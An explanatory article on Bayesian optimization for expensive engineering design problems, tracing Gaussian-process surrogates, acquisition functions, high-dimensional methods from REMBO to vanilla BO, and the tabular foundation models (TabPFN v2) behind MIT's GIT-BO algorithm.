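# An AI model for spreadsheet data that speeds up engineering design

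## How engineers search for a good design when each test is expensive

In July 2026, news reports described an AI that reads Excel tables as a person would and finds the best engineering design, for example for a crash test, in seconds and about 100 times faster than older tools. The description matches GIT-BO, a search algorithm that Yu, Picard and Ahmed (2025) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced in *GIT-BO*, a May 2025 preprint that became a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. That match is the only evidence linking the reports to the algorithm. MIT News' *A “ChatGPT for spreadsheets” helps solve difficult engineering challenges faster*, published in March 2026, mentions spreadsheets, crash testing and a speedup of 10 to 100 times. Digital Watch's *AI tool from MIT speeds up complex engineering optimisation* changed the range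 to "up to 100 times faster" in a subheading. The claim of "seconds" is harder to trace, since Yu and colleagues report minutes.

GIT-BO, an algorithm from MIT, is a variant of Bayesian optimization, which uses a fast statistical model of the tests done so far to help pick the next design to test. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces the method to a 1964 paper by Kushner and notes that engineers have used it to design systems since the 1960s. After 2012, many machine-learning researchers began using it to tune neural networks. GIT-BO follows the same general procedure but replaces the usual statistical model with a neural network trained on tables.

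### A design problem as a table

Suppose an engineer designing the front of a car can set the thickness of the steel rails that run forward from the cabin, the thickness of the bumper beam, and the length of the crumple zone. Each of these is a design variable, and the number of variables, here three, is the problem's dimension. Testing one complete design is called an evaluation. The test may be a physical crash, a computer simulation or, in research on search methods, a benchmark formula that stands in for either. The engineer records the tests in a table with one row per design, one column per variable and a last column for the result. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a higher score means a safer car.

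| Design | Rail thickness (mm) | Beam thickness (mm) | Crumple zone (mm) | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 550 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 620 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 480 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 700 | 8.3 |
| A | 2.5 | 1.6 | 640 | not tested |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 760 | not tested |

The engineer has to decide whether to test design A, design B, or one of countless others next. The relation between the variables and the score is a black-box function, meaning that the engineer can obtain the score for any chosen row but has no usable formula for it. Frazier adds that an evaluation returns only the score and not its slope, which would show, for example, whether the score rises as the rails get thicker. Newton's method and gradient descent follow the slope to better designs, so the engineer can't use them here.

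Engineers also can't test every possible design. Ten settings for each of three variables make 1,000 designs, which may already be too many. 송 (2026), in *미스트랄 AI, 24시간 걸리던 차량 충돌 해석을 수 초로…신차 개발 3년→2년 노린다*, a report for the Korean news site Wikitree, writes that a single vehicle crash analysis takes up to 24 hours. At 24 hours each, 1,000 analyses run one after another would take two years and nine months. Ten settings for each of 100 variables make 10^100 designs, and dividing them among a million computers would still leave each computer with 10^94 to test. Even with only two settings per variable, thin or thick, 100 variables make about 10^30 designs. A hundred variables is realistic for a car, which Rosen Yu told MIT News might have 300 design criteria.

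Engineers can run fewer tests by varying one variable at a time and holding the rest fixed. For 100 variables with ten settings each, that takes about 1,000 tests. But this method can miss good designs because variables interact. Thicker rails might improve the score only if the crumple zone is also longer, and an engineer who changes the rails alone, sees the score fall and moves on will never test the two changes together.

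Engineers can test only a small fraction of the possible designs. Frazier puts the typical limit at a few hundred tests, most often because each one takes hours. The limit can also be money, for laboratory materials or rented computers, or the patience of a human subject who has to answer a question at every step.

### One round of the search

Bayesian optimization begins with a batch of designs spread over the whole space, chosen before any results are available. Frazier mentions drawing them uniformly at random. Yu and colleagues started each search with 200 designs drawn by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every variable into as many slices as there are designs and uses each slice once. The rail thickness therefore takes 200 values spread evenly from thinnest to thickest, and so does every other variable. The values are shuffled so that thin rails do not always go with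 thin beams. The engineer evaluates the whole batch and fills in the first 200 rows.

Next the computer fits a surrogate model to those rows. A surrogate is a statistical model that is quick to run and predicts the result of an evaluation nobody has run, along with how uncertain that prediction is. Many older engineering methods also search with a surrogate, but Frazier distinguishes Bayesian methods by their use of Bayesian statistics to build it. The surrogate starts from a probability distribution over what the black-box function might look like and updates that distribution with every new row.

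A surrogate prediction takes a tiny fraction of the computing time of a crash simulation, so the computer can make thousands of them. It scores untested designs with an acquisition function, which combines a design's predicted quality and the uncertainty of that prediction into one number. This replaces one hard search over the real objective with a long series of easier searches over the acquisition function. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a tutorial, points out that the acquisition function is far easier to evaluate than the real objective, and that the computer can also calculate its slope.

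The design with the highest score is tested in the simulator or on the test track, and the engineer or a script adds the result to the table as a new row. The next round starts by refitting the surrogate to all 201 rows. When the budget runs out, the engineer usually picks the tested design with the best result. Frazier also allows picking the design with the highest predicted result, even if nobody has tested it.

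### The usual surrogate: a Gaussian process

Most Bayesian optimization uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate. It predicts similar results for similar designs, and the correlation it assumes between two results depends on how far apart the designs are.

Suppose that before any test the model puts every design at a score of 8, with a standard deviation of 2. One test of a 2.0 mm rail then gives a score of 10. For any other thickness, the model first computes a similarity to the tested rail:

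similarity = exp(−(gap / length-scale)²)

The gap is the difference in thickness. The length-scale is a parameter that fixes how far one can move along a variable before the results stop resembling each other; take it to be 1 mm. A 2.3 mm rail has a gap of 0.3 mm and a similarity of 0.91. A 3.5 mm rail has a gap of 1.5 mm and a similarity of 0.11. The prediction then moves from 8 toward 10 in proportion to the similarity, and the uncertainty shrinks:

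predicted mean = 8 + similarity × (10 − 8)

predicted standard deviation = 2 × √(1 − similarity²)

For the 2.3 mm rail, this gives a mean of 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. For the 3.5 mm rail, it gives a mean of 8.2 with a standard deviation of 2.0, almost the same as the model's prediction before the test. The test reduces uncertainty much more for nearby designs than for distant ones. For the tested rail itself, the similarity is 1, so if the test has no noise, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is zero.

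With several variables the model keeps a separate length-scale for each, divides each gap by its own length-scale, squares the results and adds them up. This is how a Gaussian process can represent the fact that some variables matter and others hardly do. Stretch the length-scale for rail thickness from 1 mm to 5 mm, and the 3.5 mm rail gets the prediction that the 2.3 mm rail had before: thickness now has to change five times as much to make the same difference. (Frazier writes the formula with a multiplier for each variable where this one has a length-scale, which comes to the same thing turned upside down. He also describes a second common similarity formula, the Matérn kernel.)

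Nobody knows the right length-scales in advance, so the computer has to estimate them from the table. The simplest approach Frazier describes is maximum likelihood. The computer tries a set of length-scales, calculates how probable the observed results would be if those were the true ones, and adjusts them to find the set that makes the results most probable. Sometimes this gives unreasonable values, such as ones that make the function jump about between neighbouring designs. The engineer can then add a prior that favours reasonable values. A more thorough approach averages the predictions over many plausible sets, but it needs more computing.

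To predict from many rows at once, a Gaussian process needs the similarity of every row to every other row, because two nearly identical tests should not count as two independent pieces of evidence. These similarities form a square table, with 40,000 entries for 200 rows and 490,000 for 700. The model then has to solve a system of equations built on that table, and the work grows with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the rows multiplies the work by eight. If a search starts from 200 designs and adds 500 more, solving the final system takes about 43 times as much work as solving the first. Estimating the length-scales requires solving such a system again for each set the computer tries, and the standard procedure repeats the refitting after every new result.

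More variables also make it harder for the model to predict how untested designs will perform. A problem with 100 variables has 100 length-scales, all of which must be estimated from the same few hundred rows. Designs also tend to lie farther apart, because differences in 100 columns add up. A typical untested design therefore resembles none of the tested ones, and the model falls back on its starting assumption. Frazier puts the limit for most successful applications at about 20 variables, far below the 300 in the car example.

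### Choosing between a safe bet and an uncertain one

In the table, design A is close to design 2, the best so far, while design B is far from everything tested. The surrogate might predict a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 for A, and a mean of 9 with a standard deviation of 2 for B. The engineer then has to decide which one to test.

GIT-BO answers with an acquisition function called the upper confidence bound:

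score = mean + β × standard deviation

The number β sets how much a design's uncertainty adds to its score, and Yu and colleagues fixed it at 2.33. Design A then scores 10 + 2.33 × 1 = 12.33 and design B scores 9 + 2.33 × 2 = 13.66, so B goes to the simulator next, although the surrogate predicts a worse result for it. The score is an optimistic forecast, and the rule picks the design with the highest one. If the surrogate's uncertainty is right and follows the bell curve, a design's result will exceed its score, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, only about once in a hundred times. The two designs would tie at β = 1, and at β = 0 the rule would compare only the means and pick A.

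Testing B pays off in either case, up to a point. A result of 11.5 would make it the best design in the table. A result of 7 would be a wasted simulation in one sense, but the uncertainty around B would collapse, the scores of its neighbours would drop, and the next round would look elsewhere. A search that only ever tested the highest predicted mean could spend its whole budget in the neighbourhood of design 2. The opposite error is possible as well: with a very large β the search keeps visiting remote corners and never refines anything. (When the aim is to make something small, such as the weight of the car, the rule flips to the mean minus β standard deviations, and the lowest score wins.)

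Other acquisition functions can lead to a different choice. As Brochu and colleagues (2010) describe in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, these functions generally give a high score where the prediction is high, the uncertainty is great, or both, but they weight the two differently. Probability of improvement is the chance that a design will beat the best result so far. With that best at 9.4, the chance is 73 percent for A and 42 percent for B. Expected improvement, which Frazier calls the most common choice, also accounts for the size of the gain by averaging the amount by which a design would beat the record, counting any failure to beat it as zero. B comes much closer on this measure, at 0.61 against 0.77 for A, but A still scores higher. So from the same two predictions, both improvement rules select A for the crash simulator, while the upper confidence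 bound with β = 2.33 selects B. None of these rules is wrong, and *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* attributes the difference to what the user values, which may be a better result right now or better knowledge of where the best design lies.

All three rules need the model's predicted mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation). Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) point out in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* that, under a Gaussian process, the popular acquisition functions depend on the model only through these two values. Any other model that can supply a mean and a variance for an untested row can therefore replace the Gaussian process without changing the rest of the loop. GIT-BO depends on being able to make this substitution.

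### Counting tests and counting hours

Researchers usually compare search methods by their regret, the gap between the best result found so far and the best possible result. If the best possible score for the car were 12, the best score in the table above, 9.4, would give a regret of 2.6. A score of 11.5 for design B would reduce it to 0.5. Regret defined this way can only fall or stay level as rows are added. The best possible result is often known exactly for benchmark formulas but usually not for realistic problems, where researchers use the best result anyone has found instead.

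Yu and colleagues plot regret in two ways, against the number of evaluations and against the running time in seconds. These can rank the same methods differently, because the time a search takes has two parts. Evaluation time goes into testing designs, that is, into the simulations or the crashes. Optimizer overhead is the computing time that goes into choosing the next design: fitting the surrogate, predicting, scoring candidates. For a search that tests one design at a time,

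total time = number of evaluations × (evaluation time + overhead per step)

A method can save time by needing fewer evaluations to reach a given result, by taking less time to choose each one, or both. A plot of results against the number of evaluations shows only the first saving.

Choosing each design faster matters less when evaluations take longer. Yu and colleagues timed 500 steps of several methods, each starting from 200 designs, and averaged the times over their test problems. GIT-BO took 2,734 seconds, or about 5.5 seconds per step. SAASBO, a Gaussian-process method from 2021 for problems with many variables, took 13,870 seconds, or about 28 per step. TuRBO, a Gaussian-process method from 2019 that searches small regions, was much faster than both, at 444 seconds. Benchmark evaluations of this kind generally take little time. If the totals are treated as pure overhead, the gap of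 about 11,100 seconds between GIT-BO and SAASBO would stay the same as evaluations got longer, but it would be a smaller share of the total time.

| Time per evaluation | 500 steps with SAASBO | 500 steps with GIT-BO | SAASBO's total divided by GIT-BO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.0 hours | 54 minutes | 4.4 |
| 1 minute | 12.2 hours | 9.1 hours | 1.3 |
| 1 hour | 504 hours | 501 hours | 1.006 |
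| 24 hours | 500.2 days | 500.0 days | 1.0003 |

If each simulation takes a day, a fivefold cut in overhead saves only about three hours over a year and four months. An engineer in that position should care almost entirely about reducing the number of simulations, and it is worth waiting 28 seconds, or even 28 minutes, for a better choice of the next design.

A search method's own computing time matters more when evaluations are faster. In December 2026 the French AI company Mistral announced Crashtral, a model that predicts within seconds how a vehicle's structure deforms in a frontal impact. Such a model shortens each evaluation, but engineers still need a way to choose the next design. If it cut one evaluation from 24 hours to 10 seconds, 500 evaluations would take 83 minutes, and SAASBO's overhead of nearly four hours would take up about three quarters of the total search time.

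## Searching among hundreds of variables: methods from 2013 to 2024

For most of the 2010s, researchers agreed with Frazier that Bayesian optimization works up to about 20 variables. Hutter, Zoghi and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings*, put the limit at 15 to 20, and in their own test with 25 variables the standard method only matched picking designs at random. Most of the methods that followed assume that the black-box function has a simple hidden structure. In 2024, a group at Lund University found that an ordinary Gaussian process with a few settings changed could match or beat most of these methods.

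### Why a hundred variables are harder than three

This difficulty is usually called the curse of dimensionality. It includes the growth in both the number of possible designs and the distance between them as variables are added. If every variable is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as is standard, the squared gap between two randomly chosen designs averages 1/6 in each variable. With D variables, their squared distance therefore averages D/6, and the typical distance grows with the square root of D. The table below shows the similarity at that typical distance, calculated with the formula from the previous section and every length-scale set to 0.5.

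| Variables | Typical distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 0.0003 |
| 75 | 3.5 | about 10^-22 |
| 300 | 7.1 | about 10^-87 |

Testing one design gives a little information about a typical other design when there are 3 variables, and none when there are 75. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) ran the same kind of calculation on whole sets of designs. With 24 variables and length-scales of 0.5, even 5,000 evenly spread designs were practically unrelated to each other under their model.

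Longer length-scales would make the designs similar again, but the computer has to estimate them from the table. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, proved that a small table cannot determine them. The likelihood depends on the length-scales only through the distances between pairs of tested designs. Ten designs make 45 pairs, so with more than 45 variables there are more length-scales than distances. The computer can then change the length-scales in some combination without altering the likelihood, even though the predicted score for an untested design may change. A table of 200 designs has 19,900 pairs, so this argument no longer applies for a few hundred variables, but different length-scales can still fit the table almost equally well.

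*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) also describes a numerical obstacle. The computer improves its length-scales by following the slope of the likelihood. If the length-scales start out short, all the similarities are almost zero and a small change barely affects them, so the slope vanishes. The length-scales then stay at the software's default values.

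The acquisition function goes flat for a similar reason. Far from every tested design, the predicted mean and standard deviation are the same everywhere, so the computer has no slope to climb and proposes one of its random starting points. Papenmeier and colleagues observed this even with LogEI, a numerically steadier version of expected improvement. Many earlier papers had instead blamed a tendency to pick uncertain designs at the edges of the space. Hvarfner and colleagues dispute that this tendency is built into expected improvement. They proved that when the model treats the tested designs as unrelated, the rule gives higher scores to candidates close to the best design so far.

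### Random embeddings and additive models

Hutter and colleagues called their remedy REMBO, for random embedding Bayesian optimization. It assumes the function has a low effective dimensionality, meaning its value changes along only a few directions in design space. A direction can be a single variable or a combination of many.

REMBO first picks a small number d, say 2, and fills a matrix A of D rows and d columns with random numbers from a bell curve. It then searches over points y that have only d coordinates, and turns each one into a full design by the multiplication

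x = A y

If a variable falls outside its allowed range, REMBO moves the design to the nearest allowed design. The Gaussian process can then work with 2 coordinates, however many variables the design has.

A random slice can contain a good design when only some of the variables matter. Suppose a function has two variables and only one of them matters, but nobody knows which. A search along the diagonal, where both variables change together, covers every value of each, so it must include the best value of the one that matters. Hutter and colleagues proved more generally that if d is at least the effective dimensionality, then for any design there is, with probability 1, a point y that gives the same result.

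The proof omits the limits on the variables and on y, which cause failures in practice. The group hid a two-variable formula among 25 variables and gave each run 500 evaluations. In 13 of 50 runs, the best design lay outside the box that REMBO searched. Four independent embeddings would all miss it about 0.5 percent of the time, but each would get only 125 evaluations. *A warped kernel improving robustness in Bayesian optimization via random embeddings* (2014) makes the same criticism, that splitting the budget or raising d slows the search.

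Where the assumption held, REMBO did as well with a billion variables as with 25. It did less well at tuning 14 settings of a body-part classifier for Microsoft's Kinect camera. All 14 seemed to matter, and standard Bayesian optimization could beat REMBO.

Additive models instead assume that the score is a sum of functions, each of only a few variables. A function of 100 variables might split into 50 functions of two variables, and a Gaussian process can learn a two-variable function from few rows. In 2015, Kandasamy and colleagues used groups of variables that didn't overlap, and later researchers allowed overlap.

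Finding the groups is difficult because there are about 10^78 ways to sort 100 variables into pairs. In *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019), Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues did not include methods that learn the grouping in their comparison, because these typically train a large number of Gaussian processes, one for each candidate structure. In 2023, Ziomek and Ammar drew groupings at random instead of learning them. But if a grouping wrongly separates rail thickness from crumple-zone length, the model cannot represent thicker rails that help only when the crumple zone is longer.

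### TuRBO: a box around the best design

Eriksson and colleagues, then mostly at Uber, developed TuRBO, which searches inside a trust region instead of modelling the whole space. The trust region is a box centred on the best design so far. Designs in a small box are close together, which solves the distance problem. With 100 variables and length-scales of 0.5, two random designs have a similarity of about 10^-29 if they come from the full space, and 0.51 if they come from a box with sides of 0.1.

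TuRBO changes the size of the box as it searches. By default, according to *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023), the box's sides start at 0.8 of each variable's range and double after three improvements in a row, up to 1.6. They halve after a run of failures. Once they fall below about 0.008, which takes seven halvings from the starting size, TuRBO discards the box and starts a new one. The box is also longer along variables with long length-scales, where the score changes slowly, and shorter along the rest.

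TuRBO chooses a design by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one random function from the Gaussian process's distribution and taking the candidate that does best on it. Most candidates are copies of the best design with about 20 variables changed, so the search is even more local than the box alone would make it.

On a robot-pushing task with 14 variables, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 evaluations. An earlier method, based on many additive models, had a reported median of 8.3 after 30,000. TuRBO also needs no strong assumption about the function. But with 100 variables, even its first box covers only about two ten-billionths of the search space. TuRBO can run several boxes at once, but *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) points out that they share no information, and that researchers had seen little benefit from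 using more than one. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) still treats combining local speed with a consistent global model as an unsolved problem. Eriksson and colleagues also designed TuRBO for thousands of evaluations, which is too many for an engineer running day-long crash simulations.

### SAASBO and BAxUS: fewer variables at a time

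*High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Sparse Axis-Aligned Subspaces* (Eriksson and Jankowiak, 2021) introduced SAASBO, a method for problems with hundreds of variables and only a few hundred evaluations. SAASBO keeps the full space and assumes that most variables have little effect. In a Gaussian process, a variable has little effect when its length-scale is very long, which makes its inverse squared length-scale close to zero. SAASBO places a prior on the inverse squared length-scales that concentrates near zero, so the model initially treats most variables as having almost no effect.

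The prior is a half-Cauchy distribution, which has a long tail. Half of its values lie below its scale parameter, but about 6 percent exceed ten times that parameter. The model can therefore readily give a variable a large influence when the rows contain strong evidence that it affects the score. Ordinary maximum likelihood has no prior to keep influences small, and Eriksson and Jankowiak write that it typically gives most variables some influence and overfits drastically.

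SAASBO is slow because it averages its predictions over many sampled sets of length-scales. Besides the usual computation, which grows with the cube of the number of rows, each set requires work that grows in proportion to the number of variables. Its designers recommend it for up to about 500 rows. Its other weakness is that it is "axis-aligned", as its name says, meaning that it looks for important variables but not important mixtures of them. If the score depends on the difference between variables 3 and 7, SAASBO has to treat both as important and learn a function of two variables where a function of their difference would do. Eriksson and Jankowiak considered this an acceptable tradeoff, since a search over all possible mixtures would be slower and easier to overfit, and SAASBO still did well when they rotated a test function so that its important directions no longer lined up with single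 variables.

BAxUS, which Papenmeier, Nardi and Poloczek introduced in 2022, returns to embeddings but increases their size during the search. It sorts the variables at random into a few groups and moves all the members of a group together, some in the opposite direction, so a search over 100 variables might begin with a handful of controls. When progress stalls, BAxUS splits the groups, which gives the search more controls. Every earlier row of the table remains usable, because a design in which a whole group moved together is still possible after the group splits.

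Yu and colleagues note that embedding methods get worse when the low-dimensional structure is weak or the method misidentifies it. Benchmarks can also overstate how well BAxUS works. Tang and colleagues left BAxUS out of their graphs for two standard formulas because its starting designs gave almost exactly the best possible result. One was the Styblinski–Tang function, a sum of identical terms, one per variable, whose best design has the same setting for every variable. A method that moves variables together has a good chance of starting near such a point, but an engineer can't expect the best car design to have the same setting for every variable.

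### An ordinary Gaussian process with longer length-scales

Hvarfner and colleagues argued that all these methods work for the same reason. Searching fewer directions, shrinking the box and switching variables off all make designs more similar to each other under the model, so each test gives information about more designs. In their view, the obstacle was that standard software assumed short length-scales, and therefore a very complicated function, rather than the number of variables itself.

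To correct this, they made the length-scales grow with the square root of D, as the distances do. A length-scale of 0.5 for 3 variables becomes 5 for 300, and the similarity of a typical pair in the table above rises from 10^-87 to 0.14. They made the change in the prior, so a length-scale can still end up higher or lower if the rows support it. They also fixed the model's overall variance at 1, because estimates of it tend to shrink during a search, and used LogEI as the acquisition function. They called the result "vanilla" Bayesian optimization because little else about it is new.

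Hvarfner and colleagues tested the vanilla method on five tasks with 124 to 6,392 variables, starting from 30 designs and repeating each search 20 times. It came first on three tasks, including the largest, in which the variables control a simulated walking humanoid. SAASBO did better on MOPTA08, a car-design problem with 124 variables, and BAxUS did better on an 888-variable walking task, where its starting designs happened to fall near the centre of the space. Hvarfner and colleagues also tried formulas with up to 1,000 variables, of which only four or six had any effect. SAASBO, whose assumption that few variables matter fits these formulas perfectly, did best on average, but the vanilla method came second in a small fraction of the time.

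One result is especially hard to reconcile with the older view. In a task that tunes 388 settings of a machine-learning model, three settings are known to matter far more than the rest. The vanilla method beat every specialised method on this task, even though its length-scales did not consistently identify those three settings, which is the kind of structure the specialised methods were built to find.

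Using long length-scales also assumes that the score changes slowly with each variable. If the score changes quickly, a Gaussian process with long length-scales will miss those changes. But for a new problem, this assumption is easier to accept than a claim about which variables or groups matter. Hvarfner and colleagues still expect specialised methods to work better when an engineer knows that the problem has the structure those methods assume. They object to assuming such structure out of necessity.

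### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Papenmeier and colleagues accepted the result but explained it differently. They argued that part of the benefit comes from moving the length-scales out of the region where the likelihood is flat. To test this, they dropped the new prior and started maximum likelihood from a longer length-scale, √D/10. They also searched for high-scoring candidates near the best designs so far. Their method was competitive with the vanilla method on all four of their tasks and ahead on two. For problems with around 1,000 variables, they credited local search rather than an accurate model. They also warned that MOPTA08 and another popular benchmark have a simple structure that favours long length-scales, so researchers may be fitting their methods to the tests.

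Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) went further in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, replacing the Gaussian process's usual similarity formula with a linear one. A plain linear model always predicts the best result at the edge of the space, so the search keeps picking designs in the corners. They fixed this by mapping the designs onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the center. The linear model then matched the best methods on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 variables.

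This is strange, because the mapping barely changes what the model can represent. The linear models with and without the sphere predicted randomly chosen designs about equally well, and on most tasks both did worse than an ordinary Gaussian process. All three were about equally accurate on designs that a search had chosen. One possible reason is that a search stays in a small region, where almost any smooth function is close to linear. Doumont and colleagues leave the question open, but the experiment suggests that a surrogate's accuracy on random designs is a poor guide to how well a search using it will perform.

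Tang and colleagues simplified the model differently, giving all the variables one shared length-scale. On simulated functions of 100 variables, each with its own true length-scale, the shared version found better designs than the vanilla method in all three main settings. Separate length-scales did better only when the true ones differed greatly, by a factor of up to 199.

In November 2026, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) published the broadest check so far, *BO-Arena*, which compared six methods on six tasks using code they had verified against the originals. They describe the vanilla method as the state of the art and see no compelling evidence that a more complex surrogate beats it, including neural networks of the type that GIT-BO uses. Adding trust regions to the vanilla method did not help. Neither did looking for candidates near the best design, which counts against part of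 Papenmeier's explanation. Results were much less consistent on three artificial formulas with 100 variables, where a different method won each time by a wide margin, so the choice of formulas can make almost any of these methods look best.

The BO-Arena group also found that papers often compare new methods with faulty or outdated versions of old ones, and they list GIT-BO as an example. The vanilla code that Yu and colleagues released with GIT-BO checks 3 starting candidates per round instead of the original's 1,024, and differs in two other ways. GIT-BO's first author replied that the code behind the published results did not have those two differences. As of November, it was still unclear which code had produced those results.

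### Active subspaces: finding the direction from the slopes

REMBO picks its directions at random. In a 2014 paper, Constantine and colleagues described an older idea from applied mathematics, which is to find the directions by measuring slopes. The few directions along which the result changes most make up the "active subspace".

Suppose a car body has 100 panels and the safety score depends only on their total weight. (No real car is this simple.) If x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the panel thicknesses and w₁ to w₁₀₀ are the kilograms that each extra millimetre adds, then

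s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

score = g(s)

where g is some unknown curve, perhaps one that rises to a peak and falls again. All 100 variables affect the score, but only through the single number s. The slope of the score with respect to panel i is the slope of g multiplied by wᵢ. If the first three panels add 4, 2 and 1 kilograms per millimetre, their slopes might be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for a light car and −0.8, −0.4 and −0.2 for a heavy one. The size and sign change from design to design, but the ratio is always 4 to 2 to 1. That ratio is the direction to search.

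A plain average of the slopes could cancel out, since some are positive and others negative. The method therefore multiplies the slopes in pairs and averages the products over many designs:

C = average of (slopes × slopesᵀ)

This gives a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. Its eigenvectors are directions in design space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its direction. In this example only one eigenvalue is above zero, and its eigenvector points along the weights. The engineer can therefore search along one line instead of across 100 variables. Trying ten settings along that line takes ten tests, instead of the 10^100 needed to try every combination of ten settings per variable. In a real problem the eigenvalues usually shrink gradually, so the engineer keeps the few directions with the largest eigenvalues and accepts some error.

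The same example suits some of the other methods poorly. SAASBO has no irrelevant variables to switch off, because every panel affects the score. An additive model with separate groups fails if g is curved, because the effect of thickening one panel then depends on the weight of all the others. The vanilla method should work well if the panels have similar weights, because the score then changes only slowly with the thickness of any one panel.

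Slopes are slow to compute with a crash simulator that returns only a score. It has to run once for the design itself and once more for each variable the engineer nudges, so a single set of slopes for 100 variables takes 101 runs. At 24 hours each, that is more than three months. GIT-BO avoids those runs by taking the slopes from its surrogate.

### The costs that remained in 2024

Yu and colleagues name two obstacles that existing methods had not removed. The first is the time spent refitting the Gaussian process after every new result. In 2024, it was still normal to refit it to the whole table. Later research has found faster approaches. In BO-Arena, a vanilla search that fitted only the latest 100 results stayed competitive over roughly 20,000 evaluations.

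The second obstacle is that engineers must choose an assumption, or at least a prior, before seeing many results. *BO4Mob* (2025), a set of benchmarks for urban traffic, notes that how well the specialised methods work depends on how closely their assumptions match the problem, though it adds that the vanilla results may make such assumptions unnecessary. An engineer with a new simulator usually can't know in advance whether ten variables matter or all 300 do, and finding out uses some of the few hundred evaluations available for the search.

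## AI models that predict from tables, 2022 to 2026

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once, on millions of tables, that can then fill in missing values in a new table without further training. In Bayesian optimization, it can replace the Gaussian process and doesn't need to be refitted after each test. GIT-BO uses one such model, TabPFN v2, released in January 2025.

### Training a network on synthetic tables

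The training method comes from Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, a paper mainly from the University of Freiburg that appeared at a conference in 2022. They called the result a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. Like a Gaussian process, a PFN starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might describe the problem. But its developers don't need to solve any equations for that prior. They only need a program that can draw random functions from it, and they repeat these steps many times:

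1. Draw a random function from the prior.
2. Evaluate it at random points to make a synthetic table, with one row per point.
3. Hide the results in some of the rows.
4. Give the table to a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, which outputs a probability distribution for each hidden result.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly, so that the true results would have received a higher probability.

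Each round uses new tables, so memorizing old results doesn't help. The network can improve only by making better use of the visible rows.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = average of −log q(y | x, D)

Here D stands for the visible rows, x for a row whose result is hidden, y for that row's true result, and q for the probability the network assigned to y. The loss is large when the network makes a confident wrong prediction.

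The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the Bayesian ones. Suppose that, among all synthetic tables with a particular set of visible rows, the hidden result is above 10 in 70 percent of cases. Then 70 percent is the Bayesian prediction, because it weights every function by how often the prior produces it and how well it fits the visible rows. If the network gives "above 10" a probability of q, its average loss is

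−0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 0.76 for q = 0.9, and the minimum is at exactly 0.7. Hedging toward 50 percent and overconfidence both raise this value.

Müller and colleagues proved the same for whole distributions. If p is the Bayesian prediction, then

loss = average of (entropy of p + mismatch between p and q)

The entropy is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and training can't change it. The mismatch, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when q equals p. The proof shows where the minimum lies, but a network of limited size and training may not reach it.

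To test how closely a real network matches the exact Bayesian prediction, the group first drew functions from a Gaussian process with fixed length-scales, where that prediction can be computed. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones. In a harder test, the length-scales varied from table to table, as they do when an engineer starts on a new problem. The network came closer to the true prediction than two standard methods. It was over 200 times faster than the first, which estimates a single best set of length-scales, and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the second, which averages over many sampled sets, as SAASBO does. These figures exclude training the network, which its developers do only once.

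A PFN still depends on assumptions about the problem. An engineer using a Gaussian process chooses a prior for the length-scales, whereas a PFN's developers choose a prior over whole tables, and training fixes it in the weights.

### From the first TabPFN to TabPFN v2

A PFN for ordinary data needs a prior that produces realistic tables. In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) built one from random neural networks and structural causal models, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a random formula on each arrow. Simple diagrams were more likely than complicated ones. They trained a transformer on about 9 million tables generated from this prior, which took 20 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

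This first TabPFN could only sort rows into classes, such as pass and fail, and its developers recommended it for tables of up to 1,000 rows, 100 numeric columns and 10 classes. On 18 datasets within those limits, it matched the best automated machine-learning systems in less than a second on a GPU, while those systems had an hour per dataset. It did worse on tables with missing values or non-numeric categories, and its developers also said it needed to become more robust to unimportant columns. That weakness would matter in a design problem where perhaps ten of 100 variables affect the score.

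Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented TabPFN v2 in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025). The new version can predict a number, such as a safety score, as a surrogate model must. It also handles categories and missing values.

The synthetic tables for v2 all come from causal diagrams. A program picks the size of the table and draws a random diagram. Each arrow gets a random calculation, which may be a small neural network, a set of if-then rules or a sorting into categories. For every row, the program feeds random numbers into the top of the diagram and passes them down through the calculations, adding noise at each arrow. It then picks some points in the diagram as columns and another as the result. Finally, it distorts some columns, rounds others and deletes some values. Some diagrams have disconnected parts, so their tables contain columns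 unrelated to the result. Training on these tables made the network robust to unimportant columns.

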